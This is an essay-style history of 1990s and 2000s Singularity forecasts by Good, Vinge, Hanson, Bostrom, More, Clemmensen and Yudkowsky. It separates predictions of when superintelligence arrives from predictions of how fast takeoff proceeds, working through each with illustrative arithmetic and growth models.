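# When and How Fast: Arrival Dates and Takeoff Speed in Early Singularity Forecasts

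## Two separate questions: when superintelligence arrives and how fast it develops

In the 1990s and early 2000s, a loose group of programmers, futurists and science-fiction writers argued that people would build a machine more intelligent than any human. They called this event the Singularity, a word that often also covered the upheaval they expected to follow. Many expected it within a few decades, and many also thought that once it began, it would be over very quickly, perhaps in days. One of these forecasts can be right even if the other is wrong.

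An arrival-date forecast predicts when a given kind of AI will first exist. It needs to specify whether it means human-level AI, which is about as capable as a person across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which is far above the best human minds in nearly every field. A takeoff-speed forecast predicts how long the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, will last, whatever year it begins. A hard takeoff (also "fast" or "sudden") lasts minutes to months, and a soft takeoff ("slow" or "gradual") lasts years or decades. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, makes the same distinction between timelines, which are about when advanced AI comes, and takeoff speeds, which are about what happens after that.

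If human-level AI arrives in year H and the takeoff lasts D years, superintelligence arrives in year H + D. Either number can change without the other. But a forecaster who names a date for superintelligence fixes H + D, so a longer takeoff requires an earlier start. Someone who predicted in 2000 that superintelligence would exist by 2020 ruled out a thirty-year takeoff, because human-level AI did not exist yet, but could still expect a takeoff of a week or ten years.

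### The four combinations

The dates in this timeline are invented, and the viewpoint is the year 2000. H marks human-level AI and S marks superintelligence.

```
                    2000      2020      2040      2060      2080      2100
Soon, sudden             HS
Soon, gradual            H--------------S
Late, sudden                                           HS
Late, gradual                                          H--------------S
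```

Delay the soon-and-sudden case by sixty years and its takeoff still lasts a week. Stretch its takeoff to thirty years and human-level AI still arrives in 2010. As stories, the four might go like this:

- Soon and sudden: in March 2010 a laboratory's program becomes as good a programmer as the people who wrote it. They let it rewrite itself, and a week later no human can follow its work in any field.
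- Soon and gradual: the laboratory has its program in March 2010, but every round of improvement needs new chips and a year of testing. Machines outclass the best scientists in 2040.
- Late and sudden: AI research stalls for two generations. In 2070 a student finds the missing idea, and her program is superintelligent within the week.
- Late and gradual: research stalls until 2070, and the first human-level systems are slow and expensive. Engineers improve them a little each year until 2100.

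The grid is still in use. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described the same two-by-two matrix and wrote that many at the company thought "soon and gradual" was the safest quadrant.

### The singularitarians and their word

Much of the early argument took place on two email lists. The Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, began around 1991, judging by a June 1999 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist, learned that nobody had kept the five years of messages from before the 1996 archive (Yudkowsky, 1999). Yudkowsky then started SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", his label for the most startling ideas about the future. Its first message went out on February 6, 2000, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, describes SL4 as a split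 from the Extropians list, with human-level AI as its biggest topic. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000. Yudkowsky worked at the nonprofit as a research fellow.

Singularitarians were the activists among these people. An older definition had covered anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed it to people who think a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and work to create one. That definition requires no date or takeoff speed. Yudkowsky expected members to disagree about whether positive feedback was involved, and he allowed for members whose "Singularity" meant only very rapid economic progress. Singularitarians' own wording could still blur the difference between date and takeoff speed. An April 1999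 email, *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a new list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", meaning as early as possible.

Yudkowsky (2001) traced the history of the word "Singularity" in a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, had printed in March 2000. By his account, the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay made the idea widely known, first used the word for the point where prediction fails because the future contains minds smarter than the forecaster's. Other people then tried to calculate when this would happen. The most famous projection compared Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, with an estimate of the computing power a human mind requires, and gave a date of 2035. Meanwhile, another group speculated about what would happen afterwards, imagining a runaway in which AIs do the computer research and each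 doubling takes less time than the last. The two lines of thought merged, until "Singularity" could mean any graph that goes to infinity. One example, unrelated to intelligence, was a hyperbola that fitted world population well and reached infinity in 2029.

A definition of the singularity that Molloy (2000) copied to the Extropians list in September 2000 combines the date and the speed in one sentence. A "sharp" transition to runaway complexity would begin 10 to 140 years from then, depending on which expert one believed. The experts' dates were up to 130 years apart, but the definition described the transition as sharp whichever date was right. *FAI FAQ draft*, a later explainer, separated "singularity" into an intelligence explosion, an event horizon and accelerating change. The first is mainly a claim about speed. The event horizon is Vinge's idea of a point past which prediction fails,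 and most of the dates came from the idea of accelerating change.

### Seed AI and recursive self-improvement

The usual argument for a hard takeoff starts with machines that design even better machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could do this, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects this passage and many later versions of the idea. Good's forecast is conditional on such a machine existing, and his argument is the same whether that happens in 1990 or 2190.

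Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. A seed AI is a program that starts out less able than a person and is built to improve its own design repeatedly. At first, human programmers do most of the work and the program makes small changes to its own code. As it gets better, some of its changes improve the parts of it that make changes, so each later round begins with a more capable designer. In a passage that Cunningham quotes, Yudkowsky put true recursive self-improvement late in this sequence, after the program achieves general intelligence. A seed AI could therefore remain mediocre for many years, and the concept does not help predict when superintelligence will arrive.

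The loop also does not guarantee a hard takeoff. Douglas Lenat's early program Eurisko already had rules of thumb that could modify other rules, including the rules that did the modifying. In one case, it changed "investigate extreme cases" to "investigate cases close to extremes". Whether takeoff is hard depends on how much each change contributes to the next. J. S. Hall argued more generally that if humans can build an AI equal to themselves, then that AI can build another equal to itself, but it does not follow that either can improve without limit.

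AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from a hard takeoff. Recursive self-improvement could be gradual, or start out that way, and a hard takeoff could happen without it if ordinary work by human engineers produced a big enough leap.

### How sudden is "hard"?

Writers have put very different numbers on these terms. Yudkowsky gave a number in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 design document for a benevolent AI. The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum he later founded, gives a broader definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, summarises them. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by the growth of the world economy.

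| Source | Hard or fast | Soft or slow |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Days or hours | No figure |
| LessWrong | Minutes, days or months | Years or decades |
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 6* | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries ("moderate": months or years) |
| CeSIA | Days or even hours | Months or years |
| Christiano, in Cunningham | Anything that is not slow | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one |

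Definitions of takeoff speed vary, so two people can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether to call it a hard takeoff. A six-month takeoff is "hard" by LessWrong's definition, "moderate" by Bostrom's and "slow" by CeSIA's, and it would not have been "hard" under the definition in Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is also fast by ordinary standards, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year.

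Forecasters can also choose different start and end points for a takeoff. Yudkowsky let a hard takeoff begin from a "prehuman" mind. In another of the definitions that Cunningham gathered, the philosopher David Chalmers required a superintelligence to exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, and any takeoff measured to that point lasts longer than one measured to a lower level.

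### Evidence about the date

Most of the early dates came from hardware calculations, which combine an estimate of the brain's computing power with a rate at which computers improve. Yudkowsky took about 10^14 synapses operating at about 200 signals a second, and rounded up to 10^17 operations a second as an upper bound. Suppose, for illustration, that a current computer performs 10^12 operations a second. It would need to be 100,000 times faster to reach that bound, which takes between 16 and 17 doublings. That would take 33 years if computing power doubles every two years, or 25 years if it doubles every eighteen months. With a two-year doubling time, an estimate of the brain's power a hundred times lower would make the date 13 years earlier. The calculation does not cover what the machine does after it reaches the brain's computing power.

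The calculation also assumes that somebody will have written the software by then, so research progress is separate evidence about timing. Bostrom thought, for example, that a working emulation of an insect brain would make the path to emulating a human brain much clearer. But progress can also make the goal look further away. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that this can happen when researchers break a problem into many sub-problems, because they then have a list of what is left to solve.

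Funding ought to matter too, though it is hard to know how much. The guide looks briefly at one case, renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis. Measures of technical progress showed surprisingly little relationship to funding. This is only one industry, but it is a reason for caution about arrival dates derived from budgets.

### Evidence about the speed

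Bostrom's model, as *Superintelligence 6* gives it, is one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does the work itself, so that effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly. If it falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = kI² and, mathematically, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. The debate over returns to self-improvement is largely about which of these cases is closest to the truth. The constant k also matters, because exponential growth is still a soft takeoff if each doubling takes five years.

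LessWrong reports that Yudkowsky expects high returns partly because the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is small but the difference in capability is enormous, so small changes to a mind's design may have large effects. The comparison is suggestive, but evolution made those changes from outside, so it doesn't show how hard it would be for a mind to make the next change to its own design.

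The guide's author used Google to show how weak a real feedback loop can be. Suppose the company makes search 10% faster. If its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. A takeoff driven by such a loop requires a project to reach what Bostrom called crossover, the point where the system's own work accounts for most of its further improvement. The author doubted that Bostrom had shown this would come soon after human level, pointing out that effort rises in many projects that never rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs.

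Spare hardware is the next kind of evidence. If more computing power is already available than the first human-level AI needs to run (a hardware overhang), the AI's owners can make many copies of it at once.

Takeoff speed also depends on how much research has to wait for physical processes. The writer Kevin Kelly objected that faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes. If a tenth of the time in a research programme goes on experiments that can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the whole programme only ten times faster. A takeoff of thirty years would shrink to three, which is still soft. A takeoff of days would require either that the experiments be nearly unnecessary or that the AI find a way to replace them with computation. This looks much easier in software research than in chip manufacture.

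The builders might also slow a takeoff deliberately. Yudkowsky described a "controlled ascent" feature that would save the AI's state and halt it if improvement suddenly accelerated. If it worked, this feature would lengthen the takeoff without changing the date of human-level AI.

### Evidence that bears on both

A few factors affect both the arrival date and the speed of takeoff. CeSIA describes an automation loop, in which AI systems take over part of the work of designing better algorithms and chips, and an investment loop, in which useful AI attracts money for more AI. Either loop can start before human-level AI exists and bring the arrival date forward, and either can continue during the takeoff and shorten it.

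Bostrom considered the possibility that only one key idea is missing. The date would then depend on when somebody has that idea, which hardware trends cannot predict, and the takeoff after it could be very sudden. The guide's author replied that this rarely happens on a large scale, and that one could tell the same story about any technology.

Hardware also affects both the arrival date and the speed of takeoff. The mechanical nanocomputer in Yudkowsky's glossary would weigh a kilogram and perform 10^21 operations a second, 10,000 times his upper bound for the brain. Such a machine would make human-level AI easier to reach and give it a great deal of room to expand as soon as it arrived. But Altman thought shorter timelines make a slower takeoff more likely, because less computing power is lying idle if human-level AI comes while it is still scarce.

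## Vinge's 1993 essay and the critics who separated its claims

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

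Good was much surer of the explosion, which he said would "unquestionably" happen once the machine existed, than of the date. The passage Vinge quoted gives no reason for the date and no figure for how long the explosion would last. Good's machine is also superintelligent from the start, so his explosion begins where a takeoff from human level would end. No ultraintelligent machine was built in the twentieth century, so his claim that one would set off an explosion went untested.

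### Vinge's date

Vinge was a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University. He presented his essay, which also circulates as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA symposium in March 1993. The abstract forecasts both a date and a speed. Vinge wrote that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

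Thirty years from 1993 is 2023, but Vinge gave a wider range in the body of the essay. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge didn't want his deadline to shift with the date of reading, so he wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He gave no separate date for human-level AI, so his range is for H + D in the notation used above. At the end of 2026, four years of that range remain.

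Vinge based his forecast mainly on progress in hardware. He listed four ways to get superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces close enough to make the user superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on better computers, which had improved along a very steady curve for decades. Having several routes made him more confident that one would work. He thought that amplifying human minds was probably easier than building an AI from nothing, since the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He also did not expect governments to stop it, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban would only let someone else get there first.

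Nobody knew how much more powerful computers had to become to match the brain. At a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than the largest computers. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes 15 years and a ten-billionfold increase takes 50, so computers would match the brain in 2007 on the first estimate and in 2042 on the last.

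Vinge thought the larger gap, if real, might prevent a Singularity altogether. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the design work needed for further progress. He also expected the software to take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. That would delay their arrival and leave a hardware overhang when the software first worked.

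### Vinge's speed

Vinge gave his famous figure for speed in a question. After describing how the Singularity might arrive, perhaps surprising even the researchers, he asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He replied that he had only analogies to offer, and chose the rise of humankind. He did not calculate the month or the day. Elsewhere in the essay, the change comes "perhaps in the blink of an eye", or in a matter of hours, as the science-fiction writer Greg Bear had imagined it. In the same paragraph, Vinge wrote that developments once thought a million years off would probably happen "in the next century", which would fit even a soft takeoff.

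The argument behind these phrases is about how fast a designer can test ideas. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests each design in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster than brains do would bring a comparable speedup, and they would design still more intelligent machines on an even shorter time scale. This is a decent reason to expect acceleration but not any particular number of days, since people took tens of thousands of years to get from their first "what if" to a computer.

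Vinge described two intervals that are easy to confuse. He thought that if people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, they could build more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter", which is a claim about takeoff. The month or two starts later, once a superhuman intelligence exists, and is the time left before the old rules stop applying to the rest of the world.

He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would live through almost two years in each minute of ours. Speed alone might achieve little, though. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight.

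Sandberg, in *Models of Technological Singularity*, points out that the essay contains no quantitative model. Moravec later built several from Vinge's idea. In one of them, X is the world's knowledge and computer speed is V = e^X. Human researchers alone add knowledge at a constant rate, so dX/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially, which is Moore's Law. Then the computers start doing research too, in proportion to their speed:

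dX/dt = 1 + e^X

The solution is X = −log(e^(−t) − 1). It follows Moore's Law for a long time, bends upwards, and becomes infinite at t = 0. The computers' contribution equals the humans' when e^X = 1, exactly one ordinary doubling time before t = 0. If computing power had been doubling every eighteen months, this interval would be eighteen months. The model gives a duration, but calculating a calendar date would also require knowing how much research computers are doing today.

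Moravec thought V = e^X, where X is knowledge, was far too optimistic. Under weaker assumptions, a small change in the growth rate can determine whether knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. It does if it grows at the rate X(1 + (log X)²), but not at X(1 + log X).

### What was Vinge claiming?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, hoping to have it examined properly, as he relates in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, though not Good, who was also invited. Vinge answered, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks in September.

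Bostrom complained that "the singularity" could refer to at least three different things, and he defined them:

- Verticality: "A point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great."
- Superintelligence: "The creation of superhuman artificial intelligence."
- Unpredictability: "A point in time beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

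Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition. It was unclear whether a singularity would have occurred if technological progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but the future turned out to be predictable. Bostrom had raised the same problem a year earlier in an email to Dan Clemmensen, another forecaster, who used the word for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied that, by this definition, the singularity would not occur for anyone who found a way to predict something meaningful, even during immensely accelerated change.

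None of Bostrom's definitions includes a year. Bostrom (1998) argued separately, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, using estimates of the brain's processing power and of hardware progress. This date is close to Vinge's range, and a reader could accept it while rejecting Verticality.

Verticality is also broader than takeoff speed, since it covers technology in general. Bostrom expected a world with mature nanotechnology but no superintelligence to progress very fast by today's standards, but not to have a singularity, because the design problems would be huge and most products would take several years to change over. With superintelligence but no nanotechnology, he thought nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, though important features of the world might still change radically in a very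 short time.

In his reply, Vinge removed speed from the definition. He reduced his idea to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable." He called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and repeated the analogy with natural selection and human foresight to support this.

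### Doubts about the jump from human level

Most people Vinge had talked to found it hard to believe in human-level AI, but had less trouble with the idea that superintelligence would follow it. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He accepted that speeding up a human-level mind would easily produce weak superhumanity. But he argued that the fast mind would still have to wait for experiments and would still have limited imagination, and that humans can already get a lot of thinking done in a short time by dividing it among many people. He also observed that many human-level intelligences already study intelligence and have not yet made themselves smarter. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

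Human scientists are an imperfect comparison, because they can't edit their own brains and run them again, as a seed AI would. More replied that faster thinking makes no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an AI's access to its own design would quickly lead to those ideas. In 1998 nobody had any evidence about that.

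More objected to the speed and put no date on human-level AI. His objection indirectly affects Vinge's date, because that date is for superhuman intelligence. If human-level AI arrived in 2020 and the jump took a century, strongly superhuman AI would arrive in 2120, far outside Vinge's range, and only weakly superhuman AI would arrive within it.

Hanson made a different argument against the jump. He described an engineer who repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter. He thought people who expect an explosion assume that this task stays equally hard as the engineer gets better at it. On that assumption, if the first improvement takes, say, a week, each later one takes slightly less time, and the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 weeks. But if each improvement is 1 percent harder than the one before, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every improvement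 takes a week and intelligence doubles about every 70 weeks. If each improvement is 2 percent harder, every doubling takes about twice as long as the last.

Hanson expected the improvements to get harder because people make the easy ones first. He noted that schools teach the most valuable concepts early and that factory workers' productivity gains slow over time. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. In his example closest to AI, computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's Law, because the design tasks got harder too.

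The engineering example shows that a partial feedback loop can run for decades without explosive growth. But Vinge's argument is about what happens when the work no longer requires an ordinary human brain, and in all of these cases one still does part of it.

Hanson objected to the speed of the takeoff but didn't dispute Vinge's arrival date. Vinge based his date on a steady hardware trend, and Hanson was explaining why the trend was steady. Hanson accepted that uploaded and sped-up human minds would probably begin to appear within the next century. Later critics of the growth assumptions have also disputed the speed. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad calls those assumptions "undersupported" and argues against the hypothesis that self-improving agents, whenever they arrive, will quickly become far more intelligent than people.

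### Doubts about an overnight change

More also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world in hours, days or weeks, even if it appeared suddenly within a few decades. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics came first, physical changes would take time. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work around the machines. He thought a few superintelligences would make little difference to overall growth, and that a larger number would produce "a Surge, not a Singularity", speeding up growth without a break in the curve.

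These delays don't affect the arrival date, or even takeoff speed in the strict sense, because they begin after the superintelligence already exists. More was disputing the month or two. An AI could go from human level to superintelligence in a weekend and then face years of delay in getting planning permission.

Vinge replied briefly that he hoped for a soft takeoff, because it would be so much safer, but expected the transition to be "superfast" for the reason he had already given Bostrom. That reason was an analogy about simulation, which has no bearing on money or institutions. He came closer to More's point in a reply to the novelist Gregory Benford, who had argued that anyone who went through a singularity would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure, but he gave no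 figure for how soon, which was what he and More disagreed about.

### Doubts about the date

Fewer of the commentators disputed the date. Chislenko, a list regular with a strong interest in economics and AI, did, though he had once found such dates exciting. In the early 1970s his father, a theoretical biologist, drew him a graph on which the doubling times of complexity, from galaxies to modern technology, fell on a line that reached the axis in 2030. By 1998 Chislenko no longer believed in such curves. He thought people plot whatever is about to peak: first population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and now computer memory and speed. He also objected to dating AI by hardware, because better hardware doesn't supply a design. If programmers can model the intelligence of a small insect now, and have a million times the memory and speed in forty years, he argued, they will get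 "a lot of very fast insects". Chislenko doubted too that the change would be sudden, and expected periods of fast growth in many areas instead of one turning point.

Broderick, an Australian writer who called the Singularity "the Spike", was unsure of both its date and its speed, and listed them separately. He expected it in 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, but wrote that estimates of when it was due, "and even of its slope", remained elusive.

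Vinge himself described the scenario most damaging to his predicted date. In his reply to More, he imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why no Singularity had happened. The analyst's explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the principle that the effectiveness of the best possible software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each thousandfold gain in hardware would then add only the same fixed amount to the software's effectiveness. Every attempt at a very large system would fail. Vinge did not claim that the principle was true, but he thought this was the most likely way for progress to stall. If progress did stall, human-level AI might never arrive, and nobody would find out how fast a takeoff could have been.

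Vinge suggested watching how developers built the largest systems. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe as animals.

During the discussion on the Extropians list, Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, from computing spread finely through many small devices. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Two more gradual outcomes tied for third: amplified human intelligence and "Metaman", a merging of people and machines that he expected to be gentle.

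### "How soon" and "how fast"

After Vinge softened his claim that the future was unknowable, Hanson wrote to the list that the central issue was now "timing". By this he meant both parts of the forecast, that superhuman AI would arrive within a few decades and that it would transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson believed most thoughtful people would grant that something like this might happen within a billion years, and he wanted an argument for the much shorter times in the forecast.

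Hanson could find only one premise in Vinge's analogy, that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he had two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become much faster over a century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another list member, replied that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter, but would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that growth at the pace of computer hardware would mean a doubling perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

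Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager, was more willing to give numbers. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 matched his own guess, and he explained that the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts was a target date, not a prediction. On the list he claimed that with the computing power of a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. These were two separate estimates, though he based the first largely on confidence in himself.

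Vinge did not offer the analysis Hanson was asking for, and on September 16 Hanson gave up. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but that neither opinion was part of Vinge's concept of the singularity, and Vinge was not willing to defend them. This is the plainest statement of the distinction in the exchange. According to Brand's summary of a later talk in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Vinge still thought a Singularity in the next few decades was the most likely outcome and expected AIs to soar past humans "with shocking suddenness".

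### Three schools in 2007

Nine years after Hanson's discussion, Yudkowsky (2007) complained in *Three Major Singularity Schools* that people were still mixing different claims together. He sorted talk about the Singularity into the same three ideas as the FAQ draft mentioned earlier, and gave each a moderate "core" claim and a "strong" one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
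| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil and others) | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will become far stranger | Only a mind at least as intelligent could predict what a superhuman one will do |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | More intelligent minds are better at making themselves more intelligent | Each improvement triggers more than one other, and superintelligence follows rapidly |

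Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to contradict one another, and that he found it very annoying when people mashed them all into "Singularity paste". Date and speed fall under different schools, though he did not name them as the two things that people confuse. He placed Vinge only under Event Horizon, although in 1993 Vinge had based his date on a smooth hardware curve and his speed on an intellectual runaway.

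Yudkowsky compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others on average, the first one leads to ten in all and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1 others, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. The average determines whether there is a runaway, but the runaway's speed also depends on how long a round takes. Doubling takes about seven months if a round lasts a month, and about seven hours if it lasts an hour. To argue for a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky therefore needed another premise, that progress would shift from the time scale of neurons to that of transistors.

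His example of a contradiction was a forecaster who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. An intelligence explosion would break that curve, but only once the AI exists. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect a smooth trend until the AI arrives and an explosion afterward, as Vinge did in 1993.

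## Two forecasts of 1996 that drew a date and a sudden takeoff from one argument

In 1996 two members of the Extropians list published essays about the Singularity on their own web pages. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked on data communications equipment, finished a version of "Paths to the Singularity" in April, and Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" in November. Each used a single argument about computing power to conclude both that superintelligence was near and that it would develop suddenly. Yudkowsky reasoned from how fast computers were improving, and Clemmensen from the idea that the world already had enough computers.

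### Four years to infinity

In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) described his essay as an attempt to "drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The essay also urged readers to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. People remember it for a short piece of arithmetic, although forecasting was not its main purpose.

The arithmetic starts from Moore's Law, in the form that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky treated this as a fact about the people who design computers, who need two years of work to double the speed. Now suppose that AIs as capable as those people take over the designing. An AI thinks faster when it runs on a faster computer, so after the first doubling it gets through two years of work in one calendar year. (Yudkowsky called these "subjective" years, meaning time as the AI experiences it.) The second doubling therefore takes one year,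 the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

On paper, computing speed doubles infinitely many times within four years of AIs reaching human level, and so becomes infinite. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published much the same argument in 1985.

A four-year takeoff is soft by LessWrong's definition, but the speedup is sudden at the end. The computers are only twice as fast after two years and eight times as fast after three and a half. They become a thousand times as fast about a day and a half before the four years are up.

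### 2035, then 2021

The sum does not give a calendar date. Yudkowsky wrote on the list that computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence, a claim that another member, Eugene Leitl, quoted and disputed on the day of the announcement. The forecast is conditional, and the four years would be the same whenever human equivalence arrived.

The date came from a separate calculation, and Yudkowsky changed it. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reproduced the version then online, in which computers reach human equivalence "at around 2035". Yudkowsky still mentioned 2035 in the *Dr. Dobb's Journal* letter of March 2000. The year 2021 appears in a later version, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted on a blog. The passage Papworth quoted includes a question about what happens when AIs do the research. Yudkowsky (2001)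 opened *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* with the same question, so he had probably changed the date by May 2001. The 2021 date therefore looks like a revision made several years after 1996, although people often cite it as a prediction from that year.

Yudkowsky told readers they could get 2021 by taking the current speed of computers, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and seeing when "the numbers match". Read literally, this makes 2021 the year when a computer becomes as powerful as a brain. If AIs started designing computers that year, the series would end in 2025. Yudkowsky made the date's meaning less clear by adding that he would "like to do it sooner", without saying whether "it" was the match or the Singularity.

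Let C be the current speed of computers, B the speed of the brain and T the doubling time. Then:

Human-level AI = now + T × log₂(B/C)

Infinite speed = now + T × log₂(B/C) + 2T

The doubling time T is the only number that affects both the date and the length of the takeoff. If T falls from two years to eighteen months, human-level AI comes sooner and the takeoff shrinks from four years to three. B and C affect only the date. If the brain is ten times more powerful than the forecaster thought, human-level AI comes about six and a half years later at a two-year doubling time, but the takeoff still lasts four years.

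The date is very sensitive to these inputs. From 1998, the year 2035 is 37 years away, or 18.5 doublings at two years each. At eighteen months each, the same doublings would finish around 2026. If the estimate of the brain's power were also nine times smaller, the date would be 2021. Yudkowsky may or may not have made these particular changes, but together they bring the date forward by fourteen years without any new knowledge about AI.

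Leitl disagreed with Yudkowsky's inputs. He thought a 1996 workstation was equivalent to about a hundred neurons running in real time. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so a workstation would need about 30 more doublings to match it, which would take 60 years at the rate Yudkowsky assumed. Leitl also denied that computers were improving at a steady rate that could be extrapolated. He wrote that they were already in "the saturation zone" and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He expected computing power to jump when massively parallel machines became common, then stop growing at the physical limits of chip printing until nanotechnology arrived.

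Like other hardware calculations, this one simply assumes that the software will be ready in time.

### Changing the date and the takeoff separately

Suppose the software takes ten years longer than the hardware, so that human-level AI arrives in 2031. The AIs then need two years for the first doubling, one for the second and so on, and the series ends in 2035. The takeoff ends ten years later but still lasts four years. This assumes the AIs start at human speed. If hardware kept improving during the delay, they could start faster, which is the idea behind later arguments about spare hardware.

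The takeoff can also change while the date stays the same. Suppose each doubling needs k times as much work as the one before, because designers make the easy improvements first. The first doubling still takes two years. The second needs 2k years of work from designers who are now twice as fast, so it takes k years. Each later doubling takes k/2 times as long as the last. If k is below 2, the total is:

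2 / (1 − k/2) = 4 / (2 − k) years

| k | Second doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times faster) | All the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.9 years | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 20 years | Never finish |
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 67 years | Never finish |

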